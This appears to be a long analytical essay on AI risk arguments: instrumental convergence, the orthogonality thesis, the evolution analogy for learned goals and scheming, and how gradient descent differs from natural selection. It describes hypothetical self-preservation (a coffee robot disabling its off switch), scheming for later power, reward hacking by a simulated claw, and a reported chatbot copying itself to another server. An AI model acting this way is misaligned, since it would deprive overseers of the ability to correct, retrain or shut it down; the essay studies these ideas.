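Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch would remove this risk but subtract 0.05 from the total. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected value of 0.8, and disabling it has an expected value of 0.95. If disabling it subtracted 0.3 instead, its expected value would be 0.7, and the robot would do better to leave the switch alone. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to resist being switched off.

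Bostrom makes several such qualifications. Software that can copy itself might have little reason to protect any particular machine it runs on, and would have more reason to protect its goals. An agent with good advisers may not need to become more intelligent. But he warns that a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour. An agent whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check its count repeatedly, as long as it had no better use for them.

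His conclusion resembles the prediction about an AI that keeps humans around only while they are useful to it. Bostrom's agent, whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi, might cooperate with people for years because cooperation produces more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying them, it would stop cooperating. The difference is that Bostrom's agent has a final goal, which gives it a reason to cooperate or to stop.

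### No evolution, so no drives?

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but not the goal itself. In their view, people associate intelligence with dominance because it helped our primate ancestors gain status and leave offspring. Orangutans are intelligent, but they live largely solitary lives, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun added that AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich summarise the optimists' view that evolved intelligence from a distant galaxy might threaten humans, but intelligence that humans build would not.

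Heylighen adds that AI systems lack an organism's urge to find what it needs. Selection produced this urge because an organism must keep rebuilding itself or die. An AI system needs electricity and cooling, but data centre staff provide them. If the power failed, the system would simply stop. Users and developers select AI systems for usefulness, which Heylighen thinks makes the systems submissive, even to the point of flattery.

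These are good reasons to doubt that an AI would have an inborn wish to survive, and Bostrom agrees that an artificial mind need not care intrinsically about injury or reproduction. But they do not refute the argument about the coffee robot, because that robot has no such wish.

The same disagreement appears in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that humans don't behave like this, since someone who goes to get you a coffee does not first try to gather all the world's resources. Mitchell is right about people, but a person fetching coffee also cares about many other things and has little prospect of acquiring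 the world's resources. We can't infer from that person's restraint what an agent with fewer concerns and better opportunities would do.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that for an AI to care about its own survival, it would need a body whose parts depended on one another and on exchanges with the outside, with nothing guaranteed. He imagines a robot that loses its skills when it doesn't use them and overheats when it does. If asked to do a task, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. He may well be right about what caring requires, but behaviour that looks like self-protection can occur without caring, as when a chess program persistently defends its king.

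In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, TurnTrout argues that both sides of the 2019 debate should instead have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system learns to seek power, given their beliefs about the system's objective and surroundings.

### Can intelligence go with any goal?

Zador and LeCun's premise that intelligence does not supply goals is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Zador and LeCun infer that developers can give an intelligent machine harmless goals, whereas Bostrom infers that a machine's intelligence won't make its goals harmless. He adds that the thesis does not imply that it is easy to give a machine the goals one has chosen.

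Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man's indifference to that pain may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom accepts some limits. A simple system might not have the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

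Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives a stronger version, in which having a strange goal creates no difficulty for an intelligent agent beyond that of achieving it. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble planning how to make them. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same plans.

But a combination of intelligence and goals can be possible and still be very unlikely. Jessica Taylor raises this point in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, and *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* accuses writers on AI risk of defending a claim about possibility and then relying on one about likelihood. Heylighen rejects the separation of knowledge from values. He argues that animals evolved both together and that what an animal perceives depends on what matters to it. His argument casts doubt on whether anyone could build a mind by attaching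 goals to a finished intelligence. It does not limit which goals a mind could have, since a machine that wanted paperclips could learn to notice wire as readily as an animal notices food.

### Which drives follow from rationality?

Gallow turns the dispute into a probability calculation. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He treats the strength of her desire, $D(W)$, for each way the world could turn out, $W$, as a random draw. Every outcome has the same chance of pleasing her, and learning how much she likes one outcome reveals nothing about the others.

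He also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take a long time and he might fail. Bostrom's argument depends on such things being worth pursuing.

In any single decision between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. If one act is to seize resources and the other is to leave them alone, her rationality gives no grounds for expecting either. With three or more options, some biases appear. If the draws follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the spread in the expected utility of act $A$ is

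$$\sigma_A=\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

For an act certain to lead to one outcome, the square root is 1. For an act equally likely to lead to any of four outcomes, it is 0.5, because Sia's likes and dislikes partly cancel out. The certain act is therefore more likely to be her favourite, and also her least favourite. In one of Gallow's examples, her chances of picking each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%. He doubts that this bias favours the items on Bostrom's list. Sia can't know in advance what she would choose after becoming more intelligent, so enhancing her intelligence may leave more to chance.

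Gallow does find support for one item, the preservation of desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or change them so that she will certainly choose $a$. If she keeps them, she can choose the better of two outcomes, while changing them leaves her with only one. If the values of all three outcomes are drawn from the same distribution, she will prefer to keep her desires two-thirds of the time.

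The same reasoning favours acts that leave more choices for later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait and choose from nine others, today's prize is her favourite only one time in ten. But keeping more choices open is not always safer. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

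Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. These results depend heavily on drawing Sia's desires at random, as he recognises when he sets aside the objection that training makes some desires more likely than others. An agent trained to deliver parcels that likes a world with 100 deliveries will probably like one with 101, and independent draws exclude patterns like this. Gallow also allows Sia to care about the acts themselves, whereas much earlier mathematical work assumed that different acts could lead to the same outcome. An agent that cares only about distant results, and can reach them by many routes, may have more reason than Sia to gather resources. So rationality alone does not produce most of the drives on Bostrom's list, but the goals that developers train into a system still might.

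### When selection turns the drives into goals

Bostrom and Omohundro treat the drives as means to other goals, but *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues that open-ended competition would turn them into final goals. A machine devoted to paperclips would have to keep its concept of a paperclip stable while its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to refuse changes that made its motives more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that pursued capability directly. All of this takes resources, so the rivals should eventually win. An earlier post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, describes an AI's initial goal as unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point.

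This argument nearly reverses the prediction that an AI with enough computing power would have no intrinsic values. In both arguments, efficiency removes attachments such as love, but in this one it leaves an agent that wants capability for its own sake.

Much depends on how large the disadvantage is and how long competition lasts. A machine that gathers resources now to make paperclips later behaves just like one that wants resources for themselves, until it starts using them. Even a small disadvantage could matter eventually. A rival that grows 1% faster per round will have grown about 145 times as much after 500 rounds. But one system might win early and end the competition while it still had its odd goal. The essay acknowledges this as the strongest objection. Selection also need not favour intelligence. One reader cited the success of ants and suggested that swarms of simple, fast-copying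 programs might do better than very intelligent ones. Whether AI systems will face this kind of selection is a separate question.

### What would count against each view

| View | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| With enough computing power, an AI drops its intrinsic values | A system with ample computing power keeps pursuing something after learning that it serves no further purpose |
| Survival and resources are means to almost any goal (Omohundro, Bostrom) | Capable planners see that a shutdown would defeat their goal, could cheaply prevent it, and let it happen although nobody trained them to |
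| Drives come from evolution, so AI will lack them (Zador and LeCun, Heylighen) | A system protects itself although nobody selected it, trained it or told it to |
| Competition turns the drives into final goals | Competing systems that modify themselves keep narrow goals and do not lose to rivals that seek capability for its own sake |

Omohundro's wording makes his view hard to test. If drives appear unless someone counteracts them, a defender can always explain a docile system by saying that its training counteracted them. To make the view testable, the defender would have to state beforehand which kinds of training counteract the drives.

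The evolutionary argument claims that AI systems will have no survival instinct and that this makes them safe. If a robot sent to fetch coffee resisted being switched off only until it had delivered the coffee, that would count against the second claim. If it kept resisting afterwards, that would count against both. Experimenters also have to avoid giving the system a motive to preserve itself. Quanta Magazine describes a test in which a chatbot copied itself to another server after researchers had told it to achieve its goal at all costs.

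## Do human values show that training misses its target?

Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments start with an agent that already has a final goal. Which final goals training gives an AI system is a separate question, and writers on AI risk often answer it from human history. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection built humans by favouring whatever raised genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue genetic fitness. They use contraception, and they buy sweet drinks that contain no calories.
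3. So a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that pursues another.
4. AI training also selects, by keeping whatever raises a score.
5. So AI training will probably produce systems that pursue something other than the training objective.

If steps 1 and 2 are true, so is step 3. Step 5 does not follow from steps 3 and 4, because it replaces "can" with "probably". Contraception is better evidence than sweeteners. A diet drink may improve the drinker's health, whereas someone who takes the pill knows that she is avoiding a pregnancy.

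### From an analogy to a forecast

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the argument its technical vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that runs its own search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best, the network is an optimiser too. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser (they give "mesa" as the Greek for "below"). The mesa-objective is the criterion the network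 uses to choose, so it is a learned goal in a strict sense.

Nobody specifies the mesa-objective, and different mesa-objectives can earn similar rewards in training, as with the key-collecting agent. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. If the agent has learned to seek red things, it will competently navigate to the wrong place once the doors are blue and other objects are red. They call such an agent pseudo-aligned.

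Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an illustration from another field. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out routines that selection has already filtered. Humans also plan, so they can do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. Some of these things lower their fitness, and deciding not to have children is a possible example. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues add that they do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as a proof that such a mismatch can exist. They also write that researchers understand very poorly when training produces mesa-optimisers. They take the evolutionary argument only as far as step 3.

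In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares goes further and argues that an AI's good behaviour will predictably fail to carry over once its abilities reach far beyond its training conditions, a moment he calls the "sharp left turn". He compares this to human evolution. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, since they could not reason about fitness. Humans now can, but they invented condoms instead, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation. Soares says this outcome was just as predictable.

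One past case can't show that an outcome was predictable, so Soares uses a second argument to support that claim. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons work everywhere. He argues that nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its designers prefer. If this is right, it doesn't depend on how humans evolved. Soares also grants that designers who foresee the problem have a better chance of avoiding it than natural selection did.

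In September 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A lot of people want kids*, a page of the book's online supplement, answers the objection in its title. It argues that sperm banks have to pay donors, that people compete much harder for promotions than for chances to donate sperm, and that most tyrants did not use their power to father thousands of children. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a safe treatment that makes a child immune to disease by replacing all the DNA in the child's cells with other molecular machinery. They expect that parents would eventually welcome it, because parents love their children and have little interest in DNA itself. No parent has had this choice, but the love of adoptive parents for their children makes the guess plausible.

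The supplement also claims that the mismatch would be large. If an AI cared about kindness in the way that humans care about fitness, Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to invent the equivalent of birth control for kindness and to pursue "only a pointless shadow" of what people wanted. Hubinger and colleagues had said that a mismatch was possible. Soares said that it was predictable, and he and Yudkowsky say that it would be disastrous, yet all of these works use much the same evidence from human history.

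### Was fitness ever the target?

The first step of the argument treats fitness as the target of natural selection. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* calls this a misleading shorthand. It imagines a breeder who prefers light-coloured moths. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of the "light" version of a colour gene, 48 carry one and 16 carry none. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third. This raises the light version's share of the gene pool from 60% to 67.5%. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the original light copies leave an average of 45 copies each, and the original dark copies leave 32.5.

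Those two numbers are the fitnesses, and they measure how strongly the breeder favoured lightness. He wanted light moths and never tried to raise the number 45. The arithmetic would be the same if hungry birds did the choosing. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013), a paper in the philosophy of biology, similarly argues that fitness can serve as a measure of how intense selection is under each of the four definitions it examines, which is why biologists can state the basic theory without using the word "fitness".

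The traits that selection favours also change. Dark moths did better in sooty English cities, and light ones recovered once the air was cleaner. Some bacteria make a poison and its antidote. Once they have killed their competitors, every survivor has the antidote and making the poison wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, so bacteria that make the poison can thrive again. A developer who trains a network to classify pictures does not keep reversing the criterion like this.

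The essay concludes that humans mostly still want what selection favoured in their ancestors, including sex, having children and caring for them, along with many other things that compete with these. It also disputes the idea that contraception suddenly broke the link between sex and offspring, since people had long limited their families by means including infanticide and neglect. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset. On this reading, a modern city couple who stop at one child are weighing the same things foragers did. The essay therefore treats human history as weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, that an AI trained on human values would keep them as it became more capable.

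The point about the word "fitness" is correct, but it weakens the argument less than it seems to. The traits that selection favours can change while the test they have to pass stays the same. A Go program that trains against copies of itself may learn a trick that beats weak opponents, then drop it once they learn the defence, even though winning was the only thing rewarded throughout. The argument also does not need selection to aim at anything. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an online dialogue from 2023, a writer who goes by TekhneMakre came to accept that evolution has no utility function, since it does not plan, but still maintained that a process had selected very hard for one thing and produced minds that pursue another.

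Whether human values show that training misses its target depends on what evolution's target was. If it was the spread of genes, humans clearly pursue something else, but if it was a collection of traits such as parental care, humans have kept most of them. Biology doesn't settle which description to use. AI developers can at least write their training objective as a formula, though the formula may not capture what they meant.

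### Does a population of eight billion count as success?

Jacob Cannell, TekhneMakre's partner in that dialogue, accepts that evolution has something like a target and thinks humans have hit it. In *Evolution Solved Alignment*, Cannell (2023) takes the target to be roughly the number of copies of human genes. By that measure, he puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical species of great ape. There are over eight billion people, and their combined mass is six times that of all wild mammals, according to *There Are Many Threats to Humanity* by Population Connection, an advocacy group concerned about population growth. Cannell adds that if intelligent minds often escaped the pressures that made them, we should find the ruins of other clever species that stopped reproducing. But perhaps no other species ever became clever enough to leave ruins, in which case there are no earlier failures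 or successes to find.

TekhneMakre replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total population. Suppose carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but every copy of A makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. A will spread until every member of the species has it, even if the species then dies out. Gene B has the reverse effects and disappears, although it would have made the population larger. If success were measured by population size, B would count as the successful gene. Cannell answered that competition between populations can select against genes like A. TekhneMakre thinks far more of the selection that shaped humans happened within the species.

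Falling birth rates, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite, bear on these two measures differently. One commenter on Cannell's essay put world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, just above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable, and noted that many developed countries were already below that level. If the whole world fell to 1.5, each generation would be about 0.71 times the size of the one before:

$$\left(\frac{1.5}{2.1}\right)^{27} \approx 10^{-4}$$

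Humanity's 10,000-fold lead would be gone after about 27 generations, or some 800 years, a short time in evolution. By Cannell's measure, humanity's success would then be ordinary. But if everyone had reduced their fertility equally, no gene would have lost ground to any other. On the relative measure, fertility matters only where some people have fewer children than others, which the world average doesn't show.

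TekhneMakre's other objection is that the number of humans may be a side effect of technology, which people developed for their own reasons and which helped more of them survive. TekhneMakre argues that what people want shows in what they do when they are free to choose. Few men are keen to donate sperm, and many couples who could raise a child take care not to conceive one. Cannell points to men who go to great lengths to donate, some of whom have committed serious crimes to do so. TekhneMakre agrees that a few such people probably are trying to spread their genes.

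Soares responds to this kind of case by arguing that humans regularly trade fitness off against other values. He asks readers to imagine someone offering to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that does the same job for their fitness, only better. Soares says he would refuse. Most people presumably would too, and few would first work out the effect on their number of descendants.

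Cannell does not really deny any of this. He thinks individual failures are normal, since in many species most individuals never reproduce, and that only the result for the whole population matters. By analogy, he argues that a world with many AI systems would turn out well even if each system's goals were somewhat wrong, because the errors would partly cancel out. He concedes that the analogy fails if one system suddenly takes over, as if a single medieval person had gained magical powers. He gives a 50% to 90% chance that the world this person made would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness, and regards the remaining risk as high. His disagreement with Soares therefore depends largely on how many AI systems will share power, which we cannot infer from the human birth rate.

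### A goal that nobody could have had

Early humans could not have aimed at genetic fitness because they had never thought of it. mr ubik, a user of the forum LessWrong, quotes this objection: selection could not favour brains that formed values around a concept nobody had. mr ubik compares this with the ability of adults to digest milk, which selection could favour only after people began keeping dairy animals.

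Fitness is a difficult concept. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that it depends on shared genetic variation within a breeding population, so a sister counts as one-half related even though a chimpanzee shares 95% of a person's genes. Biologists have understood the full range of causes of reproductive success for a century at most. Without that knowledge, an agent trying to maximise its fitness would have failed badly.

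Pretraining on human text gives a language model ways of representing honesty before developers train it to be honest. Further training might then strengthen a motive that uses this concept, with no need for a crude stand-in. Human evolution had no existing concept of fitness to use in this way, so the stand-ins humans ended up with are poor evidence about what happens when the concept is already there.

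But early humans did have the concept of a grandchild. The number of surviving grandchildren tracks fitness much more closely than comfort or status does, and selection had a very long time to act on people's desire for them. Even so, people do not want as many grandchildren as possible. Someone who would like two may be appalled by the idea of a hundred. Having a concept of something is therefore not enough for selection to make people want it above all else.

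This may be because planning for grandchildren took more thought than it was worth, or because people were too bad at long-range planning for it to help. Both reasons should apply less to AI systems as they become more capable. It may also be that no small genetic change could strengthen such a specific desire. Whether AI training has a similar limit depends on how directly a change to a network's weights affects its motives.

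### Evolution with a choice of whole brains

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. As an aid to intuition, he imagines people who do have the concept of fitness, and asks which kind of person would come to dominate if human technology stayed at its present level while selection continued for a vastly longer time.

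- (a) People who value genetic fitness for its own sake.
- (b) People who value something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible.
- (c) People with some other long-term aim, who maximise their fitness so that their values will have more power in the future.

The first group loosely corresponds to an AI that pursues its training objective or the reward itself. The second corresponds to an AI that learns a slightly wrong goal but still earns full reward in training, and the third to a schemer.

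Carlsmith then changes the experiment to bring it closer to AI training. Genes shape values only indirectly, by building brains that learn them, whereas training adjusts the network itself. So he asks us to imagine selection acting directly on entire brains that already have the concepts needed for all three kinds of goal. He says it would be even better to imagine that selection had always worked this way, in which case people might have had quite different values from ours when they discovered evolution.

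Humans already value their children and the success of their families, which is close to valuing fitness. Under the changed rules, Carlsmith finds it easier to imagine them evolving to value something closer still. Someone who wants children would need only a modest change to want as many as possible. On the other hand, a huge number of long-term aims could lead a person into group (c), and it doesn't take much to turn modest values into ambitious ones. Carlsmith observes that many of the groups that have come closest to maximising reproduction seem to be ideological and to plan for the distant future.

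He is unsure who would win, and he lists further differences, such as the influence of culture and the fact that humans have no counterpart to an AI's later chance of escape. He estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in capable, goal-directed systems trained by standard methods, but he bases that estimate on many other considerations too.

The thought experiment yields no prediction, but it shows how much the original argument depends on two facts about human evolution: our ancestors lacked the concept of fitness, and selection could shape their values only through genes. If both facts were different, as Carlsmith imagines, it is not obvious that humans would still end up indifferent to fitness. Anyone who predicts AI behaviour from how humans turned out has to explain why these facts make no difference.

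### Would single-minded humans have been better news?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, has questioned whether the human case is bad news at all. Suppose people had turned out to care only about preserving their genes. The same analogy would then suggest that training produces AI systems that care only about preserving their weights, and such a system would have good reason to resist retraining. Garfinkel thinks that this would have been the more worrying discovery. If so, the fact that people care about other things should worry us less. Let $D$ be the claim that AI training gives dangerous results and $F$ the claim that humans care only about their genes. Then

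$$P(D) = P(F)\,P(D \mid F) + P(\text{not } F)\,P(D \mid \text{not } F)$$

The left-hand side is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so if learning that $F$ is true would raise the probability of danger, learning that $F$ is false must lower it.

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on what we compare genes to. Garfinkel compares them to a network's weights. If we compare fitness to the training objective instead, then humans who cared only about fitness would suggest AI systems that care only about their training objective. Developers would welcome that if they had written the right objective, but not in a case like the simulated claw, which earned approval by hovering in front of the ball. Garfinkel said that his argument felt a little sophistical and that he wasn't sure he endorsed it.

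Garfinkel makes more progress by looking at particular wants. Genes that stopped people from setting themselves on fire tended to survive, and people do want to avoid burning. The result for violence is mixed. People who killed at random often died or became outcasts, but killing was sometimes advantageous, and on high estimates the average ancestor killed about 0.25 people. Most people today find it very hard to kill. However, strong incentives can overcome their reluctance, a small minority hardly feel it, and it seems weaker for methods our ancestors did not have, such as drone strikes, than for older ones, such as hitting someone with a rock. Garfinkel gives this result a B minus for how reassuring it is for developers who hope to make AI systems peaceful by rewarding peaceful behaviour.

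The worry about training still holds despite his objection, because it does not depend on what humans turned out to want. Training rewards behaviour in the situations that come up, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in those situations, as the example of the red doors showed.

### What one case can support

If fitness is the criterion that shaped humans, they are good evidence that selection can produce a capable planner whose aims differ from that criterion. AI researchers hardly need this evidence any more, because the agent that kept collecting useless keys showed a similar mismatch on a very small scale, and there is no dispute about what its training objective was.

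The human case is much weaker evidence of how often processes of this kind miss their target. Suppose that, before looking at any cases, we consider every frequency from 0 to 100% equally likely. After one observed miss, the best estimate of the frequency is two-thirds, but the 95% interval runs from about 16% to about 99%. Even this estimate assumes that human evolution is a fair sample of a group that includes AI training, which the objections about concepts and genes give reason to doubt. Adding other species would not help much, since none of them has ever had the concept of fitness.

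Human history is more informative about which way goals drift. People came to want food, sex, children and the respect of others, which all used to go along with leaving descendants, rather than arbitrary things. If AI training resembles evolution in this respect, a system's learned goals are probably among the things that regularly accompanied reward during its training. That range is narrower than Soares's argument suggests, since he sees nothing that reliably pulls a capable system's goals towards its designers' goals.

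It is harder to say how far behaviour will depart from the training objective under new conditions, because human desires differ so much in this respect. The desire for sex now often leads to no offspring, whereas people who love their children still feed and protect them much as their ancestors did. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast models an AI's kindness on the desire for sex, but human history does not rule out that it would be more like parental love.

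## Where does gradient descent differ from natural selection?

Genes shape what a person wants only indirectly, by building a brain that then learns for years, whereas gradient descent adjusts a model's weights directly. One possible reason people don't want as many grandchildren as possible is that no small genetic change could have given them such a specific desire. If that is the reason, AI training may not have the same difficulty.

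### How much can a genome specify?

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A grid that marks, for every pair, whether one connects to the other has about 91,000 entries, and the worm's genome can hold some 200 million bits, which is ample room for a complete wiring plan. The human genome has no such room. Zador (2019) puts the human brain at about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least a thousand connections each, or $10^{14}$ connections. Picking out one neuron among $10^{11}$ takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need

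$$10^{14}\times 37 = 3.7\times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

The genome has about three billion letters, which can carry two bits each, so the list of connections would fill it roughly 600,000 times over. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Its size depends on what one counts. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, count only the cortex and get a factor of 100,000 to a million. *Lost in translation* allows a single bit per connection, which still makes the list about 17,000 times too long.

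The genome must therefore hold rules for growing a brain. A simple rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. But such rules limit which desires selection can install. Genes can build a sugar receptor and connect it to the parts of the brain that reinforce behaviour. A child has to learn what a grandchild is, though, and the neurons that come to represent the idea probably differ between brains, so a gene has no fixed place to attach a desire for grandchildren.

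The bottleneck still allows elaborate instincts. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Zador notes that pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows typical of their own species.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much information a small "genome" can carry. They trained a network of about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, and a much smaller network, the genome, to generate those weights. The genome took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. When the genome was 322 times smaller than the large network, the large network got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 98% after full training and 10% by guessing. When the genome was 1,038 times smaller, the large network got 79% right.

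A compact set of rules can encode a specific skill, though these tests involved much less compression than the human case. The experimenters also trained the small network to copy weights that the large one had already learned. A mouse's genes can't copy what the mouse has learned, so the experiment doesn't show that mutation and selection would find such rules.

Natural selection shapes the brain through the genome, whereas gradient descent can adjust each of a language model's weights separately at every step. Without the genome as a bottleneck, training can aim at a narrower target, but the target may still be wrong. If some of the weights already represent honesty, training can act on them directly. It can just as easily act on weights that represent sounding honest, if sounding honest raised the reward.

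### One step with two weights

Suppose a network has only two weights, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its loss is

$$U = (x_1-3)^2 + (x_2-4)^2$$

Training starts with both weights at zero, where the loss is 25. The slope there is −6 for the first weight and −8 for the second. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent raises the first weight by 0.06 and the second by 0.08.

A breeder who couldn't calculate the slope might make four copies of the network, change one weight by 0.1 in each, and keep the best copy. All five changes in the table move the weights the same distance.

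| Change | New weights | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | (0.06, 0.08) | 24.01 |
| Raise the second weight | (0, 0.1) | 24.21 |
| Raise the first weight | (0.1, 0) | 24.41 |
| Lower the first weight | (−0.1, 0) | 25.61 |
| Lower the second weight | (0, −0.1) | 25.81 |

The breeder keeps the copy with the higher second weight and gets about 80% of the improvement that the gradient step gives. But he had to test four networks, and he threw away a copy whose first weight had also changed for the better. Engineers call the underlying problem credit assignment, which means working out what each part contributed to the result. The gradient assigns credit to every weight at once. The breeder finds out only which copy did best. (Real populations do better than this breeder, because sex can bring two helpful changes together in one descendant.)

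### When random mutations follow the gradient

If mutations are equally likely to point in any direction and are kept only when the loss doesn't rise, about half are rejected. Those kept deviate to either side of the gradient descent step equally often, so over many trials the sideways parts cancel and the average change points in the same direction as that step. In the toy model, the average change has a length of about 0.03 per attempt, compared with 0.1 for the gradient step.

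Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that this holds for networks of any design. In their procedure, a program adds a small random number to every weight of a single network and computes the change in loss, $\Delta U$. It accepts the mutation with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{-\beta\,\Delta U}\right)$$

and otherwise restores the old weights. The number $\beta$ sets how strict the test is. An infinite $\beta$ rejects every mutation that raises the loss, while a finite one lets some through. If $\sigma$ is the typical size of the change to each weight, then as $\sigma$ becomes very small the average weights obey

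$$\frac{d\langle x_i\rangle}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the formula for gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. Under the strictest test, the average still moves in the direction of the gradient, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

Simulations agreed with the proof. When a network with 90 weights learned to reproduce a sine curve, individual evolutionary runs fluctuated around the path that gradient descent took, and the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it. The same happened in a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights. With a looser test ($\beta = 1{,}000$), single runs barely resembled gradient descent, but their average still followed it.

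Mutation makes less progress than gradient descent because it changes weights in random directions. The formula for the strictest test implies that, in a network with $N$ weights, a mutation makes on average only $1/\sqrt{2\pi N}$ of the progress of a gradient step of the same length, or about one part in 2,500 for a million weights. *Playing Atari with few neurons*, which trains very small networks to play video games, likewise reports that evolutionary methods generally do worse on large networks.

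Whitelam and colleagues point out that where the correspondence between blind mutation and gradient descent holds, the two methods produce the same network, which will behave the same way on new inputs. Its learned goals would also be the same whichever method produced it. So blind mutation cannot by itself explain why humans ended up with aims other than fitness, and anyone who expects gradient descent to avoid a similar outcome has to identify some other difference between the two processes.

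Gradient descent and natural selection differ in many other ways. The proof by Whitelam and colleagues covers only small changes made directly to the weights of one network. They say that more complicated schemes, such as those that mutate a network's structure or let a population exchange information, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Human evolution involved a population, sexual reproduction, and genetic mutations that affected the brain only indirectly. It also happened only once, and a single noisy run can finish far from the average. The proof also doesn't show which goals either method will produce, because if every door in training is red, neither method can distinguish seeking doors from seeking red things.

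### How often feedback comes, and what it measures

Natural selection acts on one result per life, an organism's number of offspring, which mixes the effects of thousands of genes with a good deal of luck. Pretraining measures a language model's error on every word it predicts.

Reinforcement learning on a language model lies between the two, since in its simplest version one reward covers a whole response and scales the update for every word in it. If a 300-word answer earns a high reward because its last line is correct, training also makes the compliment to the user in its first line more likely. The gradient captures exactly which weights made the words likely, but not which words earned the reward. Over many responses much of this averages out, unless compliments and correct answers regularly occur together. In that case training can't separate them, much as selection couldn't separate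 sweetness from nutrition.

Frequent feedback is also only as good as what it measures. Natural selection depends on actual descendants. A cuckoo chick can fool the birds that feed it, but those birds raise no young of their own, so feeding it does not help pass on their genes. But the people who judged the simulated claw rewarded what looked like a grip, and their feedback changed the weights to make that behavior more likely. In this respect, AI training is more likely than natural selection to reinforce behavior that only looks successful.

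### Checking the result and starting again

AI developers can save a copy of a model's weights, test it under conditions they invent, and retrain an earlier copy on different data, but nobody could do this with early humans.

How much this helps depends on whether developers can find the fault. They can read every weight, but *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* describes the resulting system as incomprehensible, because what it has learned is spread across huge numbers of interacting weights that do not divide into parts with separate functions. Tests of behaviour are easier, but the key-collecting agent would have passed any test with more boxes than keys. Fixing one fault could also bring back another. The same essay explains that a network trained on a new task tends to lose what it learned before, unless developers mix in old examples.

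### Is training more like evolution or more like growing up?

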